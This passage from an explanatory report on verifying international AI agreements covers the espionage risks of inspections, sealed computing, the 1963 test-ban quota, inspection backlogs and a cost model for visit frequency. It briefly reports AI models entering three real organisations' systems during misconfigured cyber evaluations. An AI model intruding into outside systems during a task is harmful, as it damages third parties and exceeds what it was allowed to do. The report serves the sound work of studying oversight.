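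States also worry about less obvious leaks. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even summary reports, collected over time, may reveal when and how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems might infer from records the verifier keeps today.

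Moving servers to a neutral site for inspection hides the building, the cabling and other customers' machines from inspectors, but it still exposes the servers to whoever handles them and prevents inspectors from looking for hidden rooms. If the 270 sampled servers were away for a week, the cost of downtime would rise from $21,600 to about $907,000 a visit, unless the operator had spare servers.

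Under limited access, inspectors follow an agreed route and sensitive equipment is covered. They can still see roughly how big the site is and how much cooling it has, and the covers may hide a breach. Daley argues that the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore irrelevant information. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a state.

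Sealed computing environments expose the least, because only a verdict leaves them. Today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding a secure processor to each one, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. It estimates that one version could be ready to retrofit in under two years. Verdicts can still reveal a secret if the verifier chooses the questions. If it may ask whether a training run exceeded any size it names, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, and ten answers can narrow the range to about a thousandth. The two sides therefore need to agree before the first round on the questions and how often the verifier may ask them.

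### Three visits or seven

Fear of espionage has limited the frequency of inspections before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than figures from technical experts. Inspections offered assurance but also opportunities for spying.

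The difference between three and seven inspections a year matters more for deterrence than it appears to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and five were secret tests. Inspecting three of the 50 at random would find at least one test 28% of the time, and inspecting seven would do so 55% of the time. To deter a state from cheating, the penalty would have to be more than 2.6 times the gain if the chance of being caught were 28%, but could be slightly smaller than the gain if the chance were 55%. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so they would have done better under either quota.

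The negotiators disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language as well as the quota. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors on the ground.

Daley expects the same dispute over AI and describes how it could escalate. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. If he is right, spending on ways to limit what each visit reveals may improve detection more than spending on inspectors, because governments might then accept more visits. But no protection would help if one side believed that a lead in AI would be decisive, since the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring.

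### When the examination does harm

Testing a model's hacking ability can harm people who have no part in the inspection, whereas counting chips can do little damage beyond the site. In July 2026, the Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July, as it described in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later resumed them.

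A halt in inspections first affects the most frequent checks, which usually cover the models that matter most. A six-week halt makes every monthly check overdue, along with about 46% of quarterly checks and 12% of yearly ones. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem on a larger scale. In Iran, checks on highly enriched uranium were already months overdue when the IAEA stopped all field verification there in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

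Clearing the backlog after a halt in testing can take much longer than the halt itself. Suppose ten examinations are due each month and examiners can carry out 11. Six weeks without testing leaves 15 overdue, and at one extra a month, examiners need 15 months to catch up. If they can carry out 13 a month, they need five months. An inspectorate staffed for exactly the planned number of examinations never catches up unless it drops some of them.

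A publicly known halt also gives a developer a period when no examiner will come. Hash comparisons and change tests are harmless, so they can continue and show whether a model has changed during the halt. The rules must specify who may order a halt and what evidence is enough to end it. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could cite safety to keep examiners out.

### False accusations and missed breaches

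More visits reduce the chance of missing a breach, but they also give inspectors more chances to accuse an honest operator. About 25% of American end-use checks produce unfavourable or unverified results, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Treating every unverified result as a violation would punish honest firms, while ignoring them all would let smugglers escape penalties by not responding to inspectors. The Commerce Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how the Bureau of Industry and Security documents results and assigns final ratings, which could lead to either mistake.

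The right number of visits depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that eight of the 400 clusters are in breach, and that missing all eight would cost M dollars. A visit costs c and falsely flags an honest cluster with probability a, and each false accusation costs A. If inspectors recognise every breach they visit, the best number of yearly visits under rotation, n, is roughly where the value of one more visit equals its cost:

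0.05 × M × (8/400) × (1 − n/400)^7 = c + aA

The left side shrinks as n grows, because later visits are more likely to find something that earlier ones would have found anyway. With c at $103,600, the cost of a visit in the budget above including downtime, and a at 5%, the best number of visits is:

| Cost of missing the breach | False accusation costs $100,000 | False accusation costs $10 million |
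|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 136 | 63 |
| $4 billion | 161 | 95 |

The sampling rate rises with the harm a missed violation would do and falls with the harm a false accusation would do. At the low end, a false accusation costs about as much as another visit. The harm might be greater if an operator lost customers over a public accusation, and between rival states a false accusation could end the whole agreement.

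A second check is a better way to avoid false accusations than inspecting less. If a second team checks each flagged cluster before any accusation, and its errors are independent of the first team's, the rate of false accusations drops from 5% to 0.25%. If a miss costs $2 billion and a false accusation costs $10 million, the best number of visits then rises from 63 to 128, almost as many as when false accusations cost little. The second team should use a different method, because the errors won't be independent if both teams rely on the same faulty instrument.

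Confirming a finding takes time, and some breaches need a faster response. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the verifier information but no warning. If chips are missing, taking a month to confirm the finding does little harm. If a training run is in progress, the rules could let the verifier order a short pause while the second team checks. Pausing an honest operator's 10,000 chips for two days would cost $1.2 million at the assumed rent, far less than a $10 million false accusation.
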